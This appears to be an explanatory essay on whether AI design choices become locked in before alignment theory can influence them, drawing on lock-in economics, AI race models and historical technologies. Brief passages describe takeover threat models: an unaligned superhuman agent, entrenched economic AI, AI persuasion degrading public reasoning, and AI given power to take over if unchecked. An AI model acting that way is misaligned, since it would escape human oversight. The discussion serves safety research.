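# Early lock-in of AI design choices and the time left for alignment theory

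## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making capable AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some researchers study it by experimenting with current AI models. Others use concepts and mathematics, and their results may take many years. Whether the slower work is worth starting depends partly on how much time is left, which people usually measure up to the arrival of very powerful AI. A less familiar claim is that the deadline is earlier, because companies, engineers and governments will settle the most important choices, such as what kind of AI to build and how to train it, well before then. A theory completed after those choices are settled would come too late to change them.

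### Transformative AI, timelines and alignment theory

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that economic growth in the leading countries rose from well below 1% a year to about 2% during the industrial revolution. One example of transformative AI would be a set of AI systems and robots that could do everything needed to make more of themselves, from gathering raw materials to running chip factories. People who expect fast change argue that the economy could then grow as fast as physical limits allow.

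An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or some stated milestone near it, will arrive. Two forecasters can both predict "artificial general intelligence by 2030" and expect quite different worlds if they define the milestone differently. Cotra described a panel in New York at which about seven of ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI able to do everything humans can do would exist by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she pressed some of them on the tension between these answers, they retreated to a much milder meaning of "artificial general intelligence", under which it more or less exists already.

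Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on how to make capable AI pursue intended goals. It includes agent foundations, the study of goals, decisions and agency in general. A typical problem in that field is logical uncertainty, or how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet had time to prove or refute. Alignment theory is abstract partly because many theorists believe that patches for visible failures will not carry over to much more capable systems, which would then fail in ways nobody can see. It is also abstract because, for most of the field's history, there were no powerful systems to experiment on.

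A paradigm is the general way of building AI that most of the field shares. In the current paradigm, developers pretrain large neural networks on text and then train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A program whose rules and goals engineers write by hand would belong to a different paradigm. Architecture is a narrower term for the layout of computation inside a model. Today's language models use the transformer architecture, which a developer could replace while staying inside the same paradigm.

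### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier choices affect which later choices are easy or likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) illustrates it with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway interests over which gauge to use. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union victory helped make one of them the standard in practice. Once neighbouring lines share a gauge, building a new line to match is cheaper because trains can run straight through.

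Lock-in is the state in which the people able to reverse a choice will not do so because reversing it would take too much money, time and lost performance. Together, these make up the switching cost. A railway network would be locked in to its track width if changing it meant relaying so much track and rebuilding so many wagons that no company or government would pay for it. Each choice has its own lock-in date, after which it is locked in. Economists attribute much lock-in to increasing returns, the tendency of a technology to become more attractive as more people use it.

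A choice can also last for years without being locked in, because somebody keeps wanting it. Jedlička calls early technical and governance choices "foundational imprints" when they leave durable traces in later models. He gives the example of Chinese models that decline politically sensitive requests, in line with China's binding content rules. Those refusals may persist for as long as the rules do, but they would count as lock-in only if developers would find them hard to remove after a change in the rules.

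### The usual argument against long theoretical projects

The common case against slow theory is that transformative AI may arrive soon and deep theory takes a long time, so researchers should work on methods they can apply to current or nearly current systems. A programme that needs twenty years is of little use if the systems it concerns arrive in ten, while a better way of catching deception in existing models might help next year. People apply the same reasoning to careers, where short timelines count against a long doctorate that becomes useful only at the end.

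A stronger version of the argument concerns crunch time, the last stretch before transformative AI. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online note, reports the opinion that most relevant safety work will happen then and that most present work is marginal. Its author suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but grants that it makes some sense if AI systems come to dominate alignment research. Another reason to expect useful work then is that researchers will know what the dangerous systems look like and can test methods on similar ones.

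Cotra observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe safety plans in which AI systems take on more and more of the work. Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises the plan as the company redirecting a substantial share of AI labour from further acceleration to protection when AI begins to automate AI research. Cotra thinks that if people check everything the AI systems produce, the work will slow down, but if they don't, they may hand the systems the power to take over. She also wants people to spend the time before crunch time on things that inherently take long to prepare, which leaves room for some slow research.

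*“Endgame Safety” for AGI* uses "endgame safety" to mean the safety work that people could not or did not do earlier, and that they attempt while others are already experimenting with algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable. For example, someone has to ask what happens if a particular line of the final code contains a bug, which can't be done until that line exists.

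But a plan to do *most* of the work late can succeed only if the important choices are still open when that work starts. Suppose that AI systems complete thirty years of alignment theory in the final six months, and that the theory recommends a different way of training. A company would then have to set aside its existing models, and perhaps its chips and its customers' software, while its rivals carried on. It might do so if the danger were plain enough. If it refused, the late theory could improve only the kind of system the company had already built. Those who want to prepare for crunch time recognise part of this when they say that alignment researchers will need positions close to the leading AI projects, so that developers can put their results into real systems. But such access is of limited help if the researchers' advice has become too expensive for developers to follow.

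### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made the best-known argument for counting time to an earlier date. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he wrote that people who plan around AI timelines should care about the point of no return, the day on which those working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before the milestones forecasters usually discuss, such as a doubling of world output within four years or the deployment of superhuman general AI. He credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea, that planners should focus on when they can still act rather than when the event happens.

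Kokotajlo gave three scenarios in which AI does not yet rule anything and it is already too late.

- A developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and because they make so much money, political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of positions of power.
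- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public reasoning so badly that companies and governments no longer take the risk seriously, although AI is not very capable in other respects.

He offered these imagined cases to make the idea clear, not as evidence that it is true. They also cover more than lock-in, because a point of no return concerns a group's overall influence over the future, while a lock-in date concerns a single choice. In the persuasion scenario, every technical choice might still be easy to reverse, but the group can no longer get anyone to listen. The scenario of AI spread through the economy is closest to lock-in, because the money already coming in from one set of choices prevents a change of course.

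Commenters on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected that no single day marks the loss of influence over AI. One critic compared the problem to catching a falling ball in a net. The moment when it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on the strength of the net, so nobody can use that moment to decide how strong a net to buy. The critic thought that influence over AI had been declining gradually for a long time. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. On this view, anyone pessimistic about alignment should place most of the loss in the past.

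Kokotajlo answered that he had meant a loss relative to the influence people have now. By that definition, the point of no return is still ahead, and comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". His post had already allowed that control might fade over several years, or might have begun to fade. Another commenter defended the single date as a toy model, useful because it stops people from making plans that assume full influence right up to the end.

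The critic has the stronger argument about dates, and the objection also applies to lock-in dates. Switching costs usually rise over years, and when they become too high depends on who would bear them and how badly that person wants the change. A chief executive who fears a catastrophe will accept higher costs than one who expects a slightly better product. So a claim that an AI design choice locks in by a given year means little unless it specifies the choice, who could reverse it, and how high the switching costs would have to be for them to refuse.

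### A search for examples

People in AI safety have tried to find such choices in their own field. In one online discussion, a participant asked for examples of lock-in in AI research that a fairly small group of far-sighted people could have changed and that had significant effects for decades or more. The participant could think of constitutions and major religions more easily than technologies.

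The participant's first example was Python, the language in which researchers write almost all machine-learning software. They might instead have settled on OCaml, whose strict checking of data types catches certain errors before a program runs. The second example was deep reinforcement learning, where researchers usually wrote the reward function, the formula that scores an AI agent's behaviour, by hand and in advance, although a good formula is hard to write for a complex task. The participant could imagine researchers growing comfortable with rough reward functions, filling textbooks and software libraries with them, and later building something dangerous from the results. Safer methods probably existed, such as learning from human demonstrations or training a separate model to predict which behaviour people prefer.

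The participant conceded that both examples are weak. Python is hard to replace, but a catastrophe from missing type checks seemed very unlikely. Hand-written rewards matter more, but researchers would quickly abandon them if DeepMind clearly showed that a learned reward worked better. Chatbot developers have since made rewards learned from human ratings a routine part of training, which supports the participant's doubt. The claim holds only if a single choice is both important and locked in, and neither example meets both conditions.

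One reply in that discussion pointed to graphics chips. Engineers designed them for video games, but they happen to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and hardware and algorithms have since developed around each other. Another participant thought AI research would probably have converged on something like deep learning anyway. If that is right, the choice of paradigm is hard to reverse now, but the field was never really likely to choose a different one.

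### The claim as four premises

The claim becomes easier to test when its parts stand separately.

1. Some choices about how to build AI make alignment considerably easier or harder.
2. Those choices harden before transformative AI arrives.
3. Theory, had it been ready in time, could have led people to choose better.
4. Theory cannot be ready before the choices harden.

A little notation shows how the parts fit. Let T be the year in which transformative AI arrives and L the lock-in date of some choice. Let R be the year in which theorists obtain a result that bears on that choice, and let a be the adoption lag, the time between a theoretical result and its routine use in real systems. The usual argument asks whether

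R + a < T,

and the claim replaces this with the stricter condition

R + a < L.

In an invented example, transformative AI arrives in 2040 (T), lock-in happens in 2030 (L), and a theoretical result appears in 2033 and takes two years to be adopted. The result is in use by 2035, which is five years before the usual deadline, T, but five years after the stricter one, L. The second premise, that design choices harden before transformative AI arrives, puts L before T. The fourth premise adds that theorists will miss even L. One can accept L as the deadline and still think that some theory will meet it.

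One design choice that could matter for alignment is how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the text produced while working towards an answer, and overseers check it for signs of bad intentions. In the interview with Cotra, Wiblin said this was probably still the dominant way to monitor what AI systems are doing and why. An architecture that did more of its reasoning without writing it down would give overseers less to read. If developers adopted such a design for its performance and then could not realistically go back, the first two premises would hold for that choice.

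Jedlička comes close to asserting those two premises in general terms. He says early decisions, including those about architectures, algorithms, datasets, interfaces and training, will clearly shape the course of AI. He argues from the history of technology and does not measure how hard any of these decisions would be to reverse. His main thesis is also in tension with the premises, since he expects social conflict and political reaction to make AI development branch and sometimes turn back.

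The second and third premises can conflict. Strong commercial pressure makes a choice hard to reverse, but it may also have made that choice nearly certain from the start, in which case no theory would have changed it. The claim is therefore strongest for choices that a good argument could have changed early on but not later. The number of such choices in AI is an empirical question.

Those who make the claim can point to five causes of hardening. Competition makes it risky to pause and redesign, because rivals may get ahead. Once a product is deployed, customers and other firms' software come to depend on its current behaviour. Technical standards and laws written for today's systems can make a different kind of system harder to certify or sell. Infrastructure, above all chips and data centres, favours the computations it was designed for. Finally, once developers have trained a capable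 model, its architecture limits what they can change without starting again.

### Theory that guides choices and theory for a fixed design

This deadline applies to theory that guides choices about which kind of AI to build, but not to all alignment theory. For example, an argument that reward-based training tends to produce agents with unintended goals, together with an account of a safer alternative, would have to reach developers while they can still adopt that alternative.

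Theory for a fixed design takes the kind of AI as given and tries to make it safe. One example would be a mathematical account of when a transformer's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. Such an account stays useful after developers commit to transformers. It may even become more valuable, because lock-in removes the risk that the field will abandon the architecture partway through a theorist's years of work on it.

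The boundary is not sharp, because one result can serve both purposes. A proof that a training method produces hidden goals under certain conditions gives developers a reason to avoid the method, and it shows those already committed to the method which conditions to watch for. After lock-in, only the second use remains. Agent foundations research that aims to replace the present paradigm would lose more of its value than work in most fields, while research whose results hold for any capable agent, regardless of design, would lose less.

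The same division limits how much crunch time can make up for slow progress in theory. AI systems good enough to greatly speed up theoretical research will probably appear late, near T. If the lock-in date comes before then, the extra labour will arrive too late to affect the design choices, though it can still do a great deal for theory about the design in use. Developers must adopt the results of that work before they lose control of the systems concerned, so its deadline is Kokotajlo's point of no return.

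## Economic models of lock-in and of racing

Whether alignment theory can arrive in time depends on how quickly design choices become hard to change, and why. Economists have modelled how continued adoption entrenches a technology, and AI risk researchers have modelled how rivalry leads developers to give up safety for speed. Both kinds of model are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

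The best-known model of lock-in comes from economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time to choose between two technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Their old equipment has worn out, so they can't wait. Each person takes whichever technology is better for them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. They arrive in random order, with each type equally likely to come next.

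Both technologies improve with use, because engineers learn from experience. The payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of each technology, and r and s are how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. R-adopters initially prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, while S-adopters initially prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S.

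Let d be the gap between the two technologies, n_A − n_B. An S-adopter gives up B for A when

d > (b_S − a_S)/s,

which means that A's lead is now worth more than the S-adopter's own preference. An R-adopter gives up A when B is far enough ahead, at d < −(a_R − b_R)/r. Between these two thresholds everyone takes their favourite, and the gap moves up or down by one with equal probability. Beyond either threshold, both types choose the leader, so its lead grows with every arrival and the other technology gains no more users.

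Suppose that a preference is worth 5 to either type, that each earlier adopter adds 1, and that people follow their own preference in a tie. A lead of 5 makes the two technologies equally attractive to someone who prefers the trailing one, so that person switches only when the lead exceeds 5. Because the lead changes in whole numbers, the barriers are at +6 and −6, as they would be in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model.

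The average time to lock-in follows from the square of the gap. From a gap of d, the next gap is either d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of their squares is d² + 1. So the square grows by 1 per adoption on average. It starts at 0 and equals 36 at either barrier, which means that lock-in takes 36 adoptions on average from an even start. (If people tossed a coin in a tie, the average would fall to about 29.)

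Each technology wins half the time, but early luck strongly affects which one wins. If A leads by x, its chance of winning is (x + 6)/12, so a lead of three raises it from 50% to 75%. An observer who knows everyone's preferences still can't predict the winner without knowing the order in which people arrived.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters are alike, and the first would get 10 from A and 4 from B. B improves faster and would be better once more than thirty people had adopted it. But the first person chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the second person, and so no one ever adopts B.

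Intervention becomes more expensive as the leading technology gains adopters. In the example with preferences worth 5, a subsidy of 1 would bring an S-adopter back to B when A is six ahead. After another hundred people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to be 101. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur wrote that governments would find it hard to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one can drive out the former leader.

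The example also depends heavily on its numbers. If each earlier adopter added 0.1 instead of 1, the barriers would be at ±51, and lock-in would take 2,601 adoptions on average. A market with few adopters might never lock in. This makes the model hard to apply to AI architectures, because few companies train the largest models but many engineers and customers build on them. How likely lock-in looks depends partly on which of these groups count as adopters.

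### When returns stop growing or adopters can switch

Lock-in lasts in this model because the leading technology's advantage keeps growing. Arthur pointed out that if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can share the market.

If technologies stop improving beyond a certain number of adopters, lock-in can only happen early. Suppose that in the worked example each technology stops improving after its twentieth adopter. If A gets six ahead when B has 10 adopters, A reaches its ceiling and keeps an advantage of 10, which is more than an S-adopter's preference of 5. But if B already has 16 adopters, A's advantage can never exceed 4, and S-adopters will keep choosing B.

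Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, tested a richer version by computer simulation. Adopters' preferences followed a bell curve, so most leaned only slightly towards one technology. Adopters gained from the number of users and also from the number of possible links between them, as telephone owners do. When Roedenbeck and Nothnagel switched off the increasing returns after lock-in, new adopters followed their own preferences again and market shares moved towards an even split. They concluded that lock-in can't exist unless increasing returns continue.

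The recovery may be slow because earlier adopters still count towards the total. If A leads 300 to 100 when returns stop increasing, and the next 400 people split evenly, A still has 62.5% of all adopters.

Roedenbeck and Nothnagel also objected to the fixed barrier, because real people can choose the trailing technology at any time, and enough such choices in a row could reopen the market. The two researchers instead called a market locked in when the chance of returning to equal numbers of adopters fell below 0.01%, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. A definition based on probability suits AI better, since a developer can choose a design again for each generation of models.

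If existing users can also switch, each one who moves changes the gap by two. A large enough group could then reopen the market by moving together, even though each member would lose by moving alone. This would depend on whether anybody has a reason to organise the move.

### Why avoidable lock-in may be rare

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, thought that somebody usually does. They complained that writers on path dependence run together three different things:

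- **First-degree path dependence:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second-degree path dependence:** a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree path dependence:** a better option was known and feasible, and people still failed to take it.

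Only the third-degree kind is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it needs very restrictive conditions. In the earlier example, the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B. For everyone to end up with A by mistake, someone must know that B will be better but fail to profit from knowing it, while the adopters see only their own immediate payoffs. But that person could profit by buying the rights to B, offering it cheaply to the first users and recovering the cost from later ones.

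They compared this to two towns competing for firms that benefit from having neighbours. A landowner in the better town can offer the first firms low rents, or even pay them to come, because later firms will pay more for the land. The better town creates more value in total, so its landowner can afford to outbid the other town's. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, so it leaves out this kind of bidding. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history of the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of bad lock-in.

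One weakness in their position is that they count the cost of organising a switch as a cost of switching. If consumers can't coordinate cheaply, by this accounting they are right to keep the technology they have. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel objected that, under this reasoning, the prevailing technology counts as the best one whenever nobody can profit by replacing it, even if it is technically inferior.

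The classification causes a different problem for the claim about alignment theory. If developers choose a dangerous design because the relevant theory doesn't exist yet, nobody knew better at the time, so the choice is second-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis call regrettable but not inefficient. In a footnote, they consider the reply that people could have known better if they had funded the research earlier. Their example is the suggestion that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if engineers had worked on them since about 1900. They answer that nobody can refute such a suggestion, because nobody knows what the neglected research would have found.

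The same difficulty affects the premise that earlier theory would have led to better choices. The premise may still be true, but its supporters need to say what kind of theoretical result would have changed a developer's mind.

### When other people bear the harm

The expectation that someone will profit from ending a bad lock-in is most reasonable when the people who would gain can pay for the change. Liebowitz and Margolis mention that economists think this can fail because some markets don't exist, some of the people affected are not yet born, and some can't coordinate. An AI safety risk could involve all three problems.

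Let C be what it would cost a developer to switch to a safer design. Let H be the total harm from a disaster, q the amount by which the switch lowers its probability, and k the share of the harm that the developer would bear. The switch is worthwhile for everyone together if qH > C, but it is worthwhile for the developer only if

kqH > C.

In a hypothetical case, switching to a safer design would cost a developer $1 billion and lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $10 billion, ten times the cost. But if the developer would bear only 2% of the harm, its share of the benefit is $200 million, less than the cost of switching, so it will keep the dangerous design. Even if a good alignment theory persuaded everyone that the safer design is better, the outcome might not change.

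Liability law could raise k, and a government could pay for the switch. Customers may also pay more for a safer system if the danger affects them directly. So the argument from profit still has some force, but here it depends more on public institutions than on an entrepreneur who spots an opportunity.

The calculation changes if a disaster would destroy the developer. For a company worth $500 billion, lowering the probability of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to its owners. If they believe the estimate, they should be willing to pay up to that amount for the switch out of self-interest.

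Competition can remove that incentive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a developer faces much the same catastrophe whether it moves first or second, so its choice depends only on the advantage of winning. In the inequality above, q becomes so small that even an enormous H gives the developer no reason to switch.

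This kind of failure may not require harm to others. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between developers who follow safety procedures and faster ones who ignore them. In the main version of the model, the risk falls only on the careless developer. Spreading the consequences to others did not change the results.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the trade-off between safety and speed. In their model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

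A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, it runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change when the gain and the cost are equal:

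s = μ/(en).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins and takes as many precautions as its lead allows, so its safety is Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

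With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility makes disaster more likely in every column. More teams also make it more likely, but when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut precautions in this case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

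More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks. The last two rows show that knowing every team's strength isn't always more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

All the teams would benefit from ending the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff in this model, which for two fully hostile teams is half the probability that the AI is safe. In the first row, when neither team knows any capability, each can expect 0.25. If both could make a binding promise of complete safety, each could expect 0.5. By Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, the race would be an avoidable mistake if the teams had a feasible way to make that promise binding. Otherwise, each team could improve its own chances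 by breaking the promise.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model a design that hardens over time. But stopping to change an architecture takes time, as other precautions do, and a team can pay for it only out of its lead. If D is what a developer expects to lose by falling behind during a redesign, the condition for switching becomes

kqH > C + D.

This is a different kind of lock-in from Arthur's. If rivals agreed to wait for each other, D would disappear at once, but they would still have to pay for the retraining, new software and new chips included in C. A developer with a long lead might also accept a redesign that it would refuse in a close race.

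One of their recommendations does concern the choice of design. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, because μ depends largely on the technology and is hard to change afterwards. An argument about which approaches have that property would be an example of theory guiding design choices.

### Later models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed continuously, from a complete pause to the maximum, so each can respond to what has happened. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both limit their speed to match progress on safety. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

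The same firms facing the same danger could either race or wait. Faster progress on safety makes waiting, the better outcome, easier to sustain, which gives theorists some influence over the race. But racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports, from earlier research, that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. A likely reason is that firms that respond to each other over time need to notice when a rival speeds up. In the one-shot race, by contrast, a team can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how much risk it must take to win. So openness may reduce danger if rivals can agree to slow down, and secrecy may reduce it if they can't.

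*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is worthwhile. It rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes a related case with a model of two countries. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 for a country that waits by observing a moratorium. If the outcome is safe, the losing country gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 0.1, a country that waits and loses to a rival that also waits gets 0.9, while a country that races and is certain to win can expect only 0.85. Waiting is then in a country's own interest as long as its rival also waits. If the rival races, much of the danger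 is already present, so waiting looks less attractive.

That result departs less from Armstrong and colleagues than it may appear, because their formula gives complete safety when hostility is low enough or skill matters enough. The dispute is mainly about which values are realistic, especially how much a country or company loses by coming second.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would leave less time to work on alignment and would draw resources away from safety research. In the deadline R + a < L, fewer resources would delay the theoretical result R. Racing might also bring the lock-in date L forward by making every redesign look too slow.

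None of these models gives a year for L. To estimate one, researchers would need to know how much an AI design gains from each additional user, whether those gains are levelling off, and how long a redesign would take compared with the lead of the company considering it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* partly measures the incentives by separating three reasons for a developer to keep racing: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the wish to win. But its figures come from a calibrated model of a future period of very fast AI progress, so they don't show how hard today's designs are to replace.

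## Historical cases: technologies that proved hard or easy to replace

Economic models show how lock-in can happen, but not how long it takes or how often people escape it. Older technologies give some idea of both. The designers of nuclear reactors, internet protocols, keyboards and refrigerators all made early choices that others later wanted to reverse. One reversal took about nine years, while other attempts have gone on for decades.

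### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from its fuel. Most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s, nobody knew which design would make the best power station, and engineers were also working on reactors with a graphite moderator and gas cooling, reactors that used heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), and reactors cooled by liquid sodium.

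The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover it chose a light-water design, and the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a naval design, and the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957. Robin Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the Navy's early work largely explains why light water dominates the market, even though he reports that it is considered inferior to other designs. By the time the alternatives were ready to sell, manufacturers had years of experience with light water. In Arthur's model, the Navy would be an early adopter with unusual tastes, since a power station on land doesn't need to be compact.

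Public money helped start the whole nuclear industry. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war, and it spent around 40% of its research budget on power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The department estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as all the commission's spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. These figures cover nuclear power in general, so they don't show how far the government favoured light-water reactors. The manufacturers clearly favoured them. From 1963, General Electric and then Westinghouse sold complete light-water stations at fixed prices, and at a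 heavy loss, to build up a market.

Other countries later adopted light-water reactors too. France had built its own gas-cooled graphite reactors but decided in 1969 to switch. Britain stayed with gas cooling for longer before ordering a light-water station, while Canada kept using heavy water. More than four-fifths of the world's working reactors now use light water.

It is much less certain that the rejected designs were better. The argument for gas-cooled graphite reactors is that graphite absorbs a lot of heat, so the core warms slowly if cooling fails. A light-water core can start to melt within hours, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut off the active cooling of a small helium-cooled reactor, and it cooled down without intervention.

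The alternatives had their own problems. Graphite burned in the Windscale fire of 1957, and sodium catches fire in air. Britain's gas-cooled station Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, supplied no electricity until 1983. The alternatives may have performed badly because they received less development than light water, but nobody can test this, and Liebowitz and Margolis raised the same objection about electric cars. Cowan's history is therefore good evidence that naval use influenced which design won, but weaker evidence that the winner was the wrong choice.

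Changing the design now would be expensive because a power station runs for forty years or more, and the fuel factories, operator training and safety rules are all designed for light water. But France's decision shows that a country can switch when it orders its next reactors, if it is willing to give up its experience with the old design. One large customer with particular needs and a short deadline can apparently settle a choice for an entire industry before most of the eventual users have a say.

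### Internet protocols without authentication

The internet consists of many separately run networks. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the organisation that hands out internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, counted 77,952 of them on 14 February 2026. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP's designers included no way to check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

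*Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* (Goldberg, 2014) describes how internet routing can fail. In February 2008, the Pakistani authorities wanted YouTube blocked within the country, so Pakistan Telecom announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad through PCCW, a large international provider, and within minutes at least two-thirds of the internet was directing requests for YouTube to Pakistan.

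PCCW could have prevented this by keeping a list of the addresses its customers held and ignoring their announcements of any others, a simple method that some providers had used since the late 1990s. But PCCW would have had to do the work, and the benefit would have gone to YouTube and its viewers. YouTube could not have protected itself by using such a list.

A stronger fix is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets address holders publish signed records of which networks may announce their addresses. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict those records. Deployment began in 2009, according to *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025). Records covered about 4% of routes when Goldberg wrote in 2014. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of routes had valid records by February 2026, but only 26.6% of APNIC's measuring points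 were behind networks that rejected false announcements.

The gap exists because publishing a record is easy and carries little risk, but a network that rejects announcements may cut off its own customers if somebody else's record is wrong. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* identifies fear of such outages as the main obstacle. The fear is reasonable, since a mistake in North Korea's records once took the whole country offline, as the network-monitoring company Kentik reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* (2026). The protection is stronger than the 26.6% figure suggests, because many of the largest networks reject false announcements. Kentik finds that false announcements now rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

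RPKI confirms only who may announce an address, so an attacker can still invent a path to the right network. Engineers designed another protocol, BGPSEC, to check the whole path, but it works only if every network along the path has adopted it, so the first adopter pays for it and gets almost no benefit. Goldberg adds that even networks with BGPSEC may prefer a cheap insecure route to an expensive secure one. A newer type of record makes some false paths easier to detect, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found it for only about 0.5% of networks.

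The domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, has a similar history. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false answers in it, and in January 1997 engineers published a standard for signing the answers, called DNSSEC. In 2025, 36% of lookups went through a server able to check DNSSEC signatures, and 7% of domains had signatures to check, according to figures in APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) and the trade site CircleID's explanation of what they count.

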